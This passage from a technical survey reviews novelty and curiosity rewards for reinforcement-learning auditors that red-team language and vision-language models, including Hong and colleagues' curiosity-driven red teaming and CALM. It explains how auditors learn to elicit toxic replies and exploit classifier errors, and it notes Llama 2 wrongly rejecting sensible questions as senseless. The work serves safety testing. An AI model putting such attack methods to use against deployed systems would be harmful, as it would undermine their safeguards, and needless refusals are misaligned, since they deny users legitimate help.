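
i_t = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where η is a scaling factor. The forward model keeps learning as the agent explores, so the reward for a familiar step shrinks.

The learned features are there because, as Yuan explains, predicting raw pixels can produce much the same bonus everywhere. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on intrinsic reward alone and compared inverse-model features with raw pixels, the outputs of a random network, and autoencoder features.

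In an audit, the action is a message and the next state includes the target's reply. The bonus would therefore reward messages that draw surprising replies, which is closer to what an auditor wants than rewarding unusual wording. But if the next state contains the whole transcript, the inverse model can read the auditor's message there, so φ need not represent the reply. Computing the features from the reply alone would avoid this. Sampled replies also vary at random, so the bonus can reward surprise that comes only from sampling.

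Even a perfect measure of surprise would not separate failures by cause. If a model invents founding dates for obscure companies, each new date may be hard to predict even though they all come from the same gap in its knowledge.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the need to predict what happens next. They start with a network f whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce f's outputs on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

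i(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The outputs of f serve only as targets for f̂ to learn, and f̂ learns them best for the kinds of states it has seen most. A large error therefore suggests an unfamiliar state.

With this bonus, an agent exceeded average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which ordinary exploration rarely finds any reward. Burda and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to do so without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The agent occasionally completed the first level.

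An auditor could apply the same method to embeddings of prompts, replies or whole conversations. This takes little compute and memory, since the auditor doesn't have to store and search every earlier case. But the error doesn't show which earlier cases a new one resembles, so a person reviewing the search would learn little from the error.

### Distance from a memory of past cases

The remaining approach stores earlier cases and measures how far each new one is from them. The reasoning, as the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) explains, is that states in rarely visited regions tend to be further from their nearest neighbours.

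*Never Give Up* (2020) keeps a memory of state embeddings and finds the k closest to the current one. A kernel K converts each distance d into a similarity,

K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

where d_m² is a running average of squared distances to nearest neighbours and ε is a small constant. An exact copy has a similarity of 1. The formula for the bonus, as *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) writes it, is

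i = 1 / (√ΣK + c)

where the sum runs over the k neighbours and c is another small constant.

With k = 10 and both ε and c set to 0.001, a state whose ten neighbours all lie at the average distance earns a bonus of about 9.9. If one of the ten is an exact copy, the bonus falls to 0.99, and if all ten are copies, it falls to 0.32. The sum of similarities roughly counts near-copies, so once there are any, the bonus is close to 1/√N, where N is the number of near-copies.

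*Never Give Up* empties this memory at the start of each episode and multiplies the bonus by a separate signal for novelty over the agent's lifetime. In an audit, a memory that lasts for one conversation would encourage the auditor to vary its messages within that conversation. The memory has to last for the whole search to stop the auditor from finding the same failure again in later conversations.

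### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2024. They added three terms to the usual failure score and KL penalty, so training maximises the expected value of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x | z) + λ_B · B_BLEU(x) + λ_C · B_cos(x)

Here R(y) is the toxicity score of the reply, and z is starting text the auditor reads before writing a prompt. The third term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the auditor was unlikely to write. The last two terms reward novelty, and both use a memory of every prompt the auditor has written during training.

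B_BLEU compares wording. It is the negative of SelfBLEU, a score for how many short sequences of words a prompt shares with earlier ones. B_cos compares meaning:

B_cos(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

where φ is a sentence-embedding model and the sum runs over the earlier prompts x′.

B_cos sums similarity over all earlier prompts, whereas a nearest-neighbour distance depends only on the closest ones. B_cos therefore discourages prompts that resemble many earlier ones, but hardly penalises a return to something the auditor has tried only once. Suppose a new prompt paraphrases one of 1,000 earlier prompts, with a similarity of 0.95, and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. Its average similarity is 0.101, against 0.100 for a prompt with a similarity of 0.1 to all 1,000. SelfBLEU would catch an exact copy, but not necessarily a paraphrase.

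In the simplest experiment, the GPT-2 auditor (137 million parameters) added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews, continued the text. For models that follow instructions, the auditor saw three instructions from a public dataset and wrote a fourth. Hong and colleagues added a penalty for gibberish in these experiments, whose targets included a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, Dolly-v2-7B, Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat. They also tested the method on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its prompts were again more varied than those from plain reinforcement learning, and about as successful.

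On film reviews, the novelty-rewarded auditor drew about as many toxic replies as plain reinforcement learning, with much more varied prompts. Against Dolly and the instruction-following GPT-2, it also drew toxic replies more often. The gap was largest against Vicuna and GPT-3.5. In 120,000 attempts on each, the auditor wrote about 50,000 distinct prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while the other methods typically found about 500. Plain reinforcement learning gave erratic results, with four runs against GPT-3.5 finding 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts.

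These totals count two prompts as different unless their text is identical, so they can rise without any new cause of failure, as the fuzzer AFL's counts of "unique" crashes can. All nine examples printed for Dolly from the novelty-rewarded auditor concern sex, gender or ethnicity, and several break off in mid-sentence. Hong and colleagues observed that Dolly tends to continue an unfinished prompt instead of treating it as an instruction, and that the auditor sometimes exploited this. One weakness could therefore account for many different prompts.

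In the ablations, raising the weight of the KL penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no tested weight made them both varied and effective. The SelfBLEU term alone increased variety in both wording and meaning, and combining it with the embedding and entropy terms gave the most variety overall.

Another comparison supports keeping a long memory. Hong and colleagues tested a bonus, adapted from Casper and colleagues, that rewarded the auditor for eliciting varied replies within the current batch. The auditor trained with this bonus elicited less varied replies than the one rewarded for novel prompts. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the bonus covering only one batch, which lets the auditor elicit the same replies again in the next.

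All these results depend on a classifier that both rewarded the auditor and scored its success. As a check, GPT-4 judged 3,000 of Dolly's replies for each method and agreed with the classifier about 76% of the time. In most disagreements, the classifier had labeled a reply toxic and GPT-4 had not. The classifier's scores also correlated with those of two other toxicity classifiers (0.95 and 0.92), but classifiers trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

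### What the 196 prompts against Llama 2 show

Llama-2-7b-chat was the hardest of these targets because its developers had trained it to avoid toxic replies. They had reported a 0% toxicity rate on a standard set of prompts. Hong and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier and found 196 prompts that led the model to give replies the classifier marked as toxic.

The paper prints fourteen distinct examples. The prompts range over dogs, cats, cooks, doctors, parents, college football and Spain, but the replies are much more alike. In ten of them, Llama 2 rejects the question as senseless or factually incoherent, and in three more it denies something the question assumes. For example, when the auditor asked how many dogs can be in a litter, Llama 2 replied that dogs cannot produce offspring.

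Llama 2's system prompt helps explain this. It includes an instruction to explain the problem if a question "does not make any sense, or is not factually coherent", and most of the rejections closely repeat that wording. The classifier gave the thirteen replies toxicity scores between 51% and 99%, although none of them insults the user or encourages harm. It was trained on examples of implicit hate speech, so it may have reacted to sweeping statements about what children or other groups cannot do.

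At least three of the ten questions that Llama 2 called senseless really were garbled, so it did nothing wrong there. In most of the others it wrongly rejected a sensible question, which is a failure, but not a toxic one. The simplest explanation of the thirteen replies is that Llama 2 applies the instruction about senseless questions too readily and that the failure signal is faulty. If so, one mechanism in the model would account for more than a dozen prompts that a novelty measure scores as different.

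An auditor could easily test this explanation by deleting the instruction, rerunning the prompts to see which rejections disappear, and then scoring the remaining replies with a different classifier. Without that test, we can't tell from the printed examples how many mechanisms caused all 196, because Hong and colleagues chose which ones to print and the others may be different.

The researchers also asked 16 people to spend five minutes each trying to get toxic replies from Llama 2. None of the 100 attempts scored above 50%, which the researchers took as evidence that automated search is strong. But people trying to provoke a toxic reply are unlikely to ask a harmless question such as how many dogs are in a litter, so the result may mainly show that the automated auditor was better at finding the classifier's mistakes.

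### Rewarding unusual tokens

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, moved the novelty reward from whole prompts to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They call the mixture of all the auditor's past token distributions its "policy cover". For a token with embedding h, let P(h) be its probability under the current auditor and ρ(h) its probability in the policy cover. The bonus is

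i = 1 / √(P(h) · ρ(h))

A token with a probability of 0.01 in both distributions earns 100, and one with a probability of 0.0001 in both earns 10,000. A token that was common in the past (0.01) but is rare now (0.0001) earns 1,000.

These probabilities are hard to estimate, so Zheng and colleagues use random network distillation twice and multiply the two prediction errors. One predictor learns throughout the search, so it reflects all earlier prompts, while the other starts over after each update and reflects only recent ones.

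The CALM experiments again used GPT-2 as the auditor, against GPT-2, Dolly-2-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In one task, the auditor had to write text that led the target to name a US senator. In the other, it had to write an inoffensive opening about a senator that led the target to write a toxic continuation. On the second task, CALM beat plain reinforcement learning and Hong and colleagues' method on all four targets, by more than 35% on GPT-2 and 50% on Llama-3-8B. Its success rate on Llama-3-8B was over 80% after about 15,000 queries. Adding Hong and colleagues' diversity score to plain reinforcement learning made the results worse.

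This is good evidence that a token bonus can help an auditor succeed at a specified task, but weaker evidence that it finds different failures. The bonus depends only on which tokens the auditor uses, not on their order or the target's reply, so a new kind of request in familiar words receives little bonus. In the naming task, Zheng and colleagues also tried a bonus ten times as large against Llama-3-8B. The auditor covered more names as training continued, but the entropy of its results gradually fell.

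Zheng and colleagues used a list of obscene and sexual words as the failure signal for toxicity because an auditor can learn to fool a neural classifier. But a word list also misclassifies text, and one of the printed "toxic" continuations describes a senator speaking out against sexual harassment. All four printed openings already mention an accusation, a conviction or an imprisonment, and the target continues the story. A single tendency to continue a text in the direction it started could explain all four continuations. In the other task, naming a senator is not a failure in the ordinary sense.

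### Skills and failure categories in vision-language models

Recent work on models that answer questions about images comes closer to reporting kinds of failure. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained an auditor to write questions about 1,000 photographs. In the main experiment, both the auditor and the target were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A larger model checked whether each question was valid and whether the target's answer was correct. The reward for a question is

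λ_s · (δ_memory + δ_prefix) · V · (1 − C) − λ_p · (1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly. λ_s and λ_p are weights.

The two δ terms reward novelty. δ_memory is 1 minus the highest similarity between the question and any earlier question about the same photograph that the target got wrong. δ_prefix is 1/(1 + n), where n is a visit count, the number of earlier questions that began with the same words.

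The trained auditor's questions covered 126 skills, compared with 99 to 109 for methods without reinforcement learning. Its target answered 47.6% of valid questions incorrectly, compared with at most 39.9% for those methods. Human judges agreed with the automatic scores 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the answer was wrong.

The count of 126 skills measures the range of subjects the auditor asked about, not the number of failures it found, although the paper's conclusion presents it as 16% more failures than the best alternative. Jain and colleagues asked a model what abilities each valid question required, including questions the target answered correctly. They then grouped the answers by topic and dropped groups with 20 or fewer questions.

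Several of the skills may well share a cause. The target had trouble with sign recognition, traffic-sign recognition, logo recognition, label detection and reading text, and a weakness in seeing small lettering could affect all five. A model could also fail at one skill for several reasons. It may miscount, for example, because it overlooks an object, counts one twice or misunderstands which objects the question means.

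With the 3B auditor, the error rate for spotting fine differences fell from 58.2% on the 3B target to 12.2% on an 8B target, while the rate for recognising signs fell only from 57.5% to 49.9%. These two weaknesses probably have different causes. The comparison can't isolate those causes, though, because the 8B target is newer as well as larger and differs in many other ways, and each target faced a different set of questions.

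The advantage in skills covered was also inconsistent. Jain and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning method with expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the auditor on its own successful questions, for six pairs of auditor and target. Their method found more errors in all six pairs, but it covered more skills in only three, tied in one, and covered fewer in two.

In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced AuditDM, which uses no novelty reward. They trained Gemma3-4B to write questions and request new or edited images, with a reward of 1 when the target's answer differed in meaning from other models' answers and 0 when it matched. Against PaliGemma2-3B, the trained auditor found a confirmed error in 91.1% of 20,000 attempts, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training.

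An auditor rewarded for disagreement can find errors without a list of correct answers if the comparison models are usually right. When Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 disagreements by hand, 81.3% were real errors by the target. In 11.5% the question was ambiguous, and in 7.2% the image did not contain the answer. The method can't find a mistake that the target shares with all the comparison models.

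They report more than 20 types of failure, including errors in reading clocks, comparing sizes and recognising actions. Gemma3 read each failure, summarised its "root cause" and assigned it a category. These root causes are only hypotheses, because Gemma3 did not change anything in the target to test them.

Liu and colleagues also repaired their targets. Fine-tuning Gemma3-4B on the auditor's questions and images raised its score on MMBench, a test of visual understanding, from 67.6 to 75.0. Fine-tuning on the same original images with questions from an untrained model raised it only to 69.6, so the auditor's examples helped. But the researchers trained on all the categories together, so the result doesn't show how many causes the failures had. If they had trained on clock-reading failures alone and then retested counting, colour and size, they could have seen which categories improved together.

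### Weighing novelty against failure

When an auditor's reward adds a novelty bonus to the failure score, too large a bonus can reward unusual prompts that expose few failures more than prompts that expose many. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9 for failure and 0.2 for novelty, and prompt B scores 0.1 for failure and 0.8 for novelty. With a novelty weight of 1, the total reward is 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B. With a weight of 2, it is 1.3 for A and 1.7 for B, so the auditor learns to write prompts like B.

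Hong and colleagues found that a weight of 1 worked best for each of their novelty terms, probably because the terms covered about the same range as the toxicity score. Raising the entropy weight from their usual 0.01 to 1 considerably reduced the share of prompts that drew toxic replies. They warn that the right weights may depend on the model and task, and suggest an algorithm that pursues novelty only after the main reward.

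Jain and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by multiplying novelty by failure. A question that the target answers correctly gets no reward, however new it is. This suited their experiment because the target got 32% of valid questions wrong even before the auditor's training. Where failures are very rare, a multiplied reward would give the auditor no guidance until it found one, whereas an added novelty bonus would still encourage it to explore.

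Multiplication does not make novelty free, as their ablation shows:

| Novelty terms in the reward | Valid questions answered incorrectly | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 108 |
| Memory | 56.5% | 118 |
| Memory and opening words | 47.6% | 126 |

The auditor without novelty terms found the most errors, but relied on a few question templates. With both terms added, it covered 18 more skills, but the rate at which it found errors fell by 19 percentage points. That trade-off might be acceptable in a search for distinct causes, if the extra skills led to new ones.

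The results also depended on what counted as a repeat. When Jain and colleagues counted only the first word of each question, the auditor changed that word and kept much the same templates. Counting the first two words produced far more variety, but counting four reduced it again and left only 108 skills. With four words, most openings are already rare, so the auditor learns little from the count.

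Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that a diversity term can also make training fail altogether. They trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for goals stated in plain language, many of them about computer security. Their best auditor, trained without the diversity term, succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goals used in training, compared with 34% for the untrained model.

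They then added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set written by the untrained model, and gave it the same weight as success. With Qwen3-8B also serving as target and judge, the auditor did slightly worse on familiar goals but better on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks were more varied. With Gemma-3-12b-it as target and judge, the configuration that had worked best without the novelty reward, training collapsed and the auditor almost never succeeded.

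The cause of the collapse is unclear. The configurations differed in target, judge and length of training, and Padmakumar and colleagues ran each one only once, so chance may partly explain it. They suggest that other weights might have prevented the collapse, but they did not have the computing power to try them. They also read attacks from auditors trained with the term and could not identify any new features.

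The term's design may be part of the reason. The reference set never changes, so the auditor can move away from it once and then keep repeating the same attack without losing any reward. By contrast, the bonuses based on counts, prediction errors and growing memories all shrink with repetition.

Much of the variety in this experiment came from the auditor's instructions. Each instruction combined a goal with a specific example and a way of disguising the request, and the auditor tended to follow it. AuditDM similarly starts from a different image each time. Varying the starting material avoids the need to balance novelty against failure, but the search then depends on what the material covers. Padmakumar and colleagues began with a written list of goals, so their auditor had little reason to look for kinds of failure that weren't on the list.

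## Keeping the search away from noise

A novelty reward should shrink as a situation becomes familiar, but randomness can keep it high. In the standard thought experiment, an agent watches a television showing static. It can't learn to predict the next picture, so if it earns a reward for each wrong prediction, it has no reason to leave. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues point out that a coin toss would attract the agent in the same way.

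An auditor rewarded for surprise could likewise get stuck on a target's randomly sampled replies.

### Why prediction error rewards noise

Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may have failed to find the best available predictor. Only the first is a good reason to explore further.

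Uncertainty that more data would remove is called reducible, or epistemic. Uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data is irreducible, or aleatoric. A common curiosity reward is the surprise −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome x. If outcomes really occur with probabilities p, the average surprise is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcomes, and the KL term measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. Learning reduces the KL term to zero but leaves H(p) unchanged. For a fair coin, H(p) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The agent can keep receiving that much reward on every toss, even after the predictor has learned the odds.

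The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the obvious correction of rewarding only the KL term. But the agent doesn't know p, and Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) observe in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that this makes the KL term hard to measure directly. Most of the remedies below try to get around this difficulty.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the problem formally by splitting the agent's next observation o′ into two parts:

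o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

Each observation is the sum of g(s′, a), which is determined by the next state s′ and the action a, and ε, which is unlearnable noise unrelated to how the environment works. As ε grows, it dominates the observation and therefore the reward. Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is already present, like a television left on, from noise that the agent triggers, as it would by using the remote control. The sum describes pixels better than words, but a model's sampled reply also depends partly on the prompt and partly on chance.

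### A television in a maze

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* includes a literal version of the thought experiment. The agent had to cross a simulated nine-room maze and earned a reward only at the goal, in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, but those also given a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with features from a random network and with inverse-dynamics features, which a network learns by predicting the agent's action. In long runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

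An inverse-dynamics network learns features by predicting the agent's action, so it can ignore TV static that changes by itself. If the agent holds the remote control, a new picture is evidence that it pressed the button, and representing the picture can help the network predict the action. An auditor is always in this second situation, because every random reply follows a message the auditor chose to send. Inverse-dynamics features can also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

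The researchers had not seen the problem in their ordinary video games. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) later found an example in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which a getaway car drives through mazes to reach banks. The banks move at random whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent using inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze.

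### Later tests of random network distillation

Jarrett and colleagues note that an agent using random network distillation can still get stuck on noise if the noise is varied enough, because the predictor may never learn to handle it well. Burda and colleagues argued that the method avoids errors caused by randomness, since the correct output for any given observation never changes, but each frame of static is a new observation.

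Later experiments support this objection. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the game screen with unrelated photographs, and the agent using random network distillation explored poorly. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) let an agent carry a television with unlimited channels through a maze. The agent using random network distillation did worse than one with no curiosity reward. Le and colleagues then added a memory of past prediction errors, so that only unfamiliar kinds of error produced a large reward. This improved performance by about 25%, enough to beat the agent without curiosity (0.90 against 0.85), but the television still produced higher intrinsic rewards than anything else in the maze.

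The result also depends on what the method measures. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half had a fixed picture, while each cell in the other half showed new static on every visit. They scored each method by how well a model trained on the agent's visits could predict the fixed pictures. Random network distillation ended with an error of 6.84 when it measured the pictures and 2.22 when it measured the agent's position, compared with 2.35 for random movement.

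An auditor could apply the method to prompts instead of replies, so that random replies would earn no reward. But the reward would then no longer depend on the target's behaviour, and the auditor could still create noise by writing random prompts.

### Subtracting the noise

If an agent can estimate how much of its error is irreducible, it can subtract that amount from the reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a network to predict both the next state and the variance of that state around the prediction. The reward, averaged over the components of the state, is

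(s − ŝ)² − η · σ̂²

where s is the actual state, ŝ the prediction, σ̂² the predicted variance and η a weight. For static, the two terms should roughly cancel. In small mazes of four and six rooms, a television that the agent could switch on greatly reduced exploration with an ordinary prediction-error reward, but barely affected the agent with the corrected one.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the variance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the two kinds of error are not guaranteed to separate cleanly, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. The second problem is serious for exploration, which is meant to reach such inputs.

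Bhaskara and Wang use a separate network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain after learning. After each update to the main predictor, the critic trains on the remaining error. The reward is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate. The critic only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, which is easier than learning what the cell displays. Its estimates for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 of the 35,000 steps. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half of the grid, compared with 43% for random movement, and the final error was 1.86. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method only on this small grid, so its performance on anything as complex as text is unknown.

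Jarrett and colleagues instead give the predictor information about the random part of an event after it happens. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but could explain it completely after seeing the die. The agent's reward is high only when an outcome remains hard to explain in hindsight. If the hindsight information contained the whole outcome, the predictor could explain everything and the agent would have no reason to explore, so they have to add a second term that prevents this.

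### Rewarding learning progress

An agent can also earn a reward for improving its predictions. It makes no lasting progress on static, so the reward should disappear. In the method that Hou and colleagues propose, the reward is

(expected log error before the latest update) − (log error now)

A second network estimates the expected error from recent experience. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the rewards for predictable and random images both fell to about zero after roughly 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps and gave the two kinds of image different rewards until then.

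Hou and colleagues also tested exploration in a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. Learning progress led to the widest exploration when a wall displayed static and when standing idle brought up a random photograph. Without noise, another method explored slightly more. They found a similar pattern in Mountain Car, a simple driving task, after adding an action that stopped the car and displayed random readings. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent reached.

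| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was present, but without noise it covered less than several other methods. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress varied widely.

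On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, a simpler form of learning progress ended with an error of 2.94, worse than random movement. That version compared the error on one observation before and after a single update, so chance strongly affected each reward. Hou and colleagues use an expected error because, as they prove, comparing with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. The two results are therefore compatible, though nobody has tested Hou and colleagues' version on the same grid.

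The proof that the reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing assumes independent Gaussian noise of constant size. Language model replies don't fit that assumption, because their wording hardly varies for some prompts and varies widely for others. An auditor would have to test the method on text before relying on it.

### Limiting the total bonus

Potential-based shaping limits how much reward an agent can collect from noise. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define a potential φ(h) that scores the agent's whole history h, for example by how much it has learned. The bonus at step t is

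γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

where γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the intermediate terms cancel and the total bonus is the final potential minus the initial one. With a potential between 0 and 1, an agent could watch television for a million steps and still collect no more than 1.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that if the potential has an upper limit and never falls, the policy that earns the most with the bonus will eventually be nearly optimal for the task alone. To put curiosity in this form, they use the predictor's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples as the potential. An agent cannot keep raising that accuracy by watching static. A second potential, based on the error of a fixed model, encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states.

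A bonus that doesn't distract an agent from its task may still not help it learn. In Lidayan and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, the car has to build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley before it can reach a flag on a hill. Rewarding the agent for the car's current distance from the bottom led it to avoid the flag to keep collecting the bonus. Converting this distance into a standard potential stopped the agent from avoiding the flag but didn't help it learn. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far did help.

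The guarantee is also less attractive in an audit than in a game, because an auditor may be able to maximise the failure score by repeating one reliable failure. This kind of shaping would keep the auditor from settling on noise, but would still let it settle on that failure.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose an auditor's reward equals its surprise at the target's replies, and it has two prompts. One asks for a random number from 1 to 1,000, and the target picks each number equally often. The other asks about a tax form, and the target always gives the same wrong deadline.

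The predictor starts by treating 1,000 possible replies to each prompt as equally likely, so the surprise of the first reply to either prompt is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The predictor can't improve on this for the random number. For the deadline, suppose that after seeing the same reply n times, it gives that reply a probability of n/(n + 1). All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Prompt and reward, in nats | 1st request | 2nd | 10th | 100th |
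|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number, surprise | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Random number, surprise minus true noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random number, learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong deadline, surprise | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Wrong deadline, learning progress | 6.21 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Over 100 requests, the random number yields a total reward of about 691 nats and the wrong deadline about 11.5, so an auditor rewarded for surprise would learn to ask for random numbers, which aren't failures. Subtracting the noise or rewarding learning progress removes that incentive, but the subtraction has to be accurate. If the auditor underestimates the noise by 5%, the random number still yields 0.35 nats per request, more than the wrong deadline yields on each request from the fourth onward.

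Multiplying novelty by the failure score, as Jain and colleagues did, would also remove the reward for random numbers. It would still reward randomly invented facts, because every reply would be both a failure and a surprise.

### Where the noise comes from in an audit

Larsen (2025, *The Instability of Safety*) measured how much a model's responses to the same request vary. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the sampling process). Another model classified each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The classification varied across the 20 replies for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

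At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word, between 5% and 12% of verdicts still changed across the five runs. Larsen attributes this partly to small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and partly to the judge. For one model, Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0 came from the judge alone.

These experiments found noise in audits, but none used an auditor rewarded for novelty. We infer from the games and mazes that such an auditor would get stuck on the noise. The table separates the experimental findings from this inference and gives a check for each source of noise.

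| Source of noise | Documented | Inferred | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling by the target | Larsen found refusals and compliance in response to the same request | A surprise reward would keep the auditor on such requests | Resample the same input with several seeds |
| Gibberish inputs | Hong and colleagues added a penalty for gibberish when training their auditor | Random strings could supply endless novelty | Swap the garbled part for other random characters, then for plain wording |
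| Inconsistent judge | Larsen found changes of verdict caused by the judge alone | The auditor would collect rewards for borderline replies | Score the same reply twice, then use a second judge |

An auditor can find out why a verdict changes between runs by varying one part of the process at a time. If the verdict changes when the judge scores the same saved reply again, the judge is inconsistent. If the judge is consistent but the same input and seed produce different replies, the hardware or software is probably the cause. If the reply changes only when the seed changes, the cause is sampling.

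Fixing the seed during the search would make most replies repeatable, but it wouldn't solve the noisy-TV problem. Even if a predictor memorised the number that the target gives for one prompt, the auditor could get a new number by slightly rewording the prompt. With a single seed, the auditor would also see only one of the target's possible replies to each prompt.

When a gibberish prompt causes a failure, the auditor tests whether the particular characters matter. If different random characters cause the same failure, the new strings count as the same finding. If a plainly worded prompt also causes it, the gibberish was unnecessary. If only one exact string works, the failure may still be real, and the auditor should rerun that string before deciding whether it is.

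Scoring a reply twice with the same judge can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time. For example, the classifier that marked Llama 2's harmless rejections as toxic would probably have given them the same scores again. A second judge may help, although two good judges can also disagree. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89% of the replies from the two models they both scored.

### Rare failures also look like noise

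A method that ignores randomness may also ignore a dangerous reply that the target gives only occasionally. Suppose a target gives a dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time. An auditor that stops asking the question after five ordinary replies has a 95% chance of missing the dangerous one. If users asked that question a million times, they would get about 10,000 dangerous answers.

Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures and ten when combining results across temperatures. These numbers are meant to give a reliable overall verdict on whether the model refuses a request, but they are far too small to rule out rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of responses, an auditor has less than a 10% chance of seeing it in ten samples and would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

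An auditor can learn the failure rate even if nobody can predict which run will fail. The search can therefore stop rewarding random variation without deleting the failures that variation produced. The auditor can save every reply that the failure signal flags, resample its prompt outside the search and report how often the failure recurs. One failure in 300 samples is weak evidence of the exact rate, but the saved reply proves that the target can fail this way.

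When failures are this rare, the judge's mistakes matter as much as the target's. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a target that never fails will appear to fail 1% of the time. Scoring each flagged reply again would reduce this to 0.01% if the judge's mistakes were independent. Some mistakes will recur, so a person should read the replies that are flagged both times.

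## Spreading the search evenly with state entropy

A novelty reward scores each case by comparing it with earlier ones, while state-entropy methods score the whole search by how evenly it spreads over the possible states. State entropy sounds closer to what an auditor wants, because neglecting any group of states lowers the score.

### Entropy over states and entropy over actions

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, considered an agent with no task. They write d(s) for the share of time it spends in state s, with later steps discounted by a factor γ. The agent aims to maximise the entropy of d.

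Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use a different measure, action entropy, which is how randomly the agent picks its next action. An agent can act very randomly and still stay close to where it started. Someone who tosses a coin at each step to choose between left and right along a corridor has the highest possible action entropy, but after 100 steps is typically only about 10 steps from the start. Someone who walks straight ahead has no action entropy and covers 100 steps of corridor.

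*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares two kinds of agent on a grid with two food sources. At one setting, their choices were about equally random and they survived about equally long, but one agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps and the other 3.8 times. Similarly, an auditor could choose its words very unpredictably and still keep asking the same question.

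The discount also affects the objective. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and each message is a step, everything after the first 50 messages carries about 0.5% of the weight. An auditor could therefore score almost perfectly without exploring long conversations. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) argues for instead maximising the entropy of the agent's long-run average behaviour.

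### Building a mixture of policies

Training one policy directly for even coverage is difficult. Hazan and colleagues show that averaging the action probabilities of two policies can give less even coverage than the two had on average. Their algorithm therefore keeps a collection of policies, picks one at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The state distribution of this mixture is the weighted average of its members' distributions, which makes the entropy much easier to maximise.

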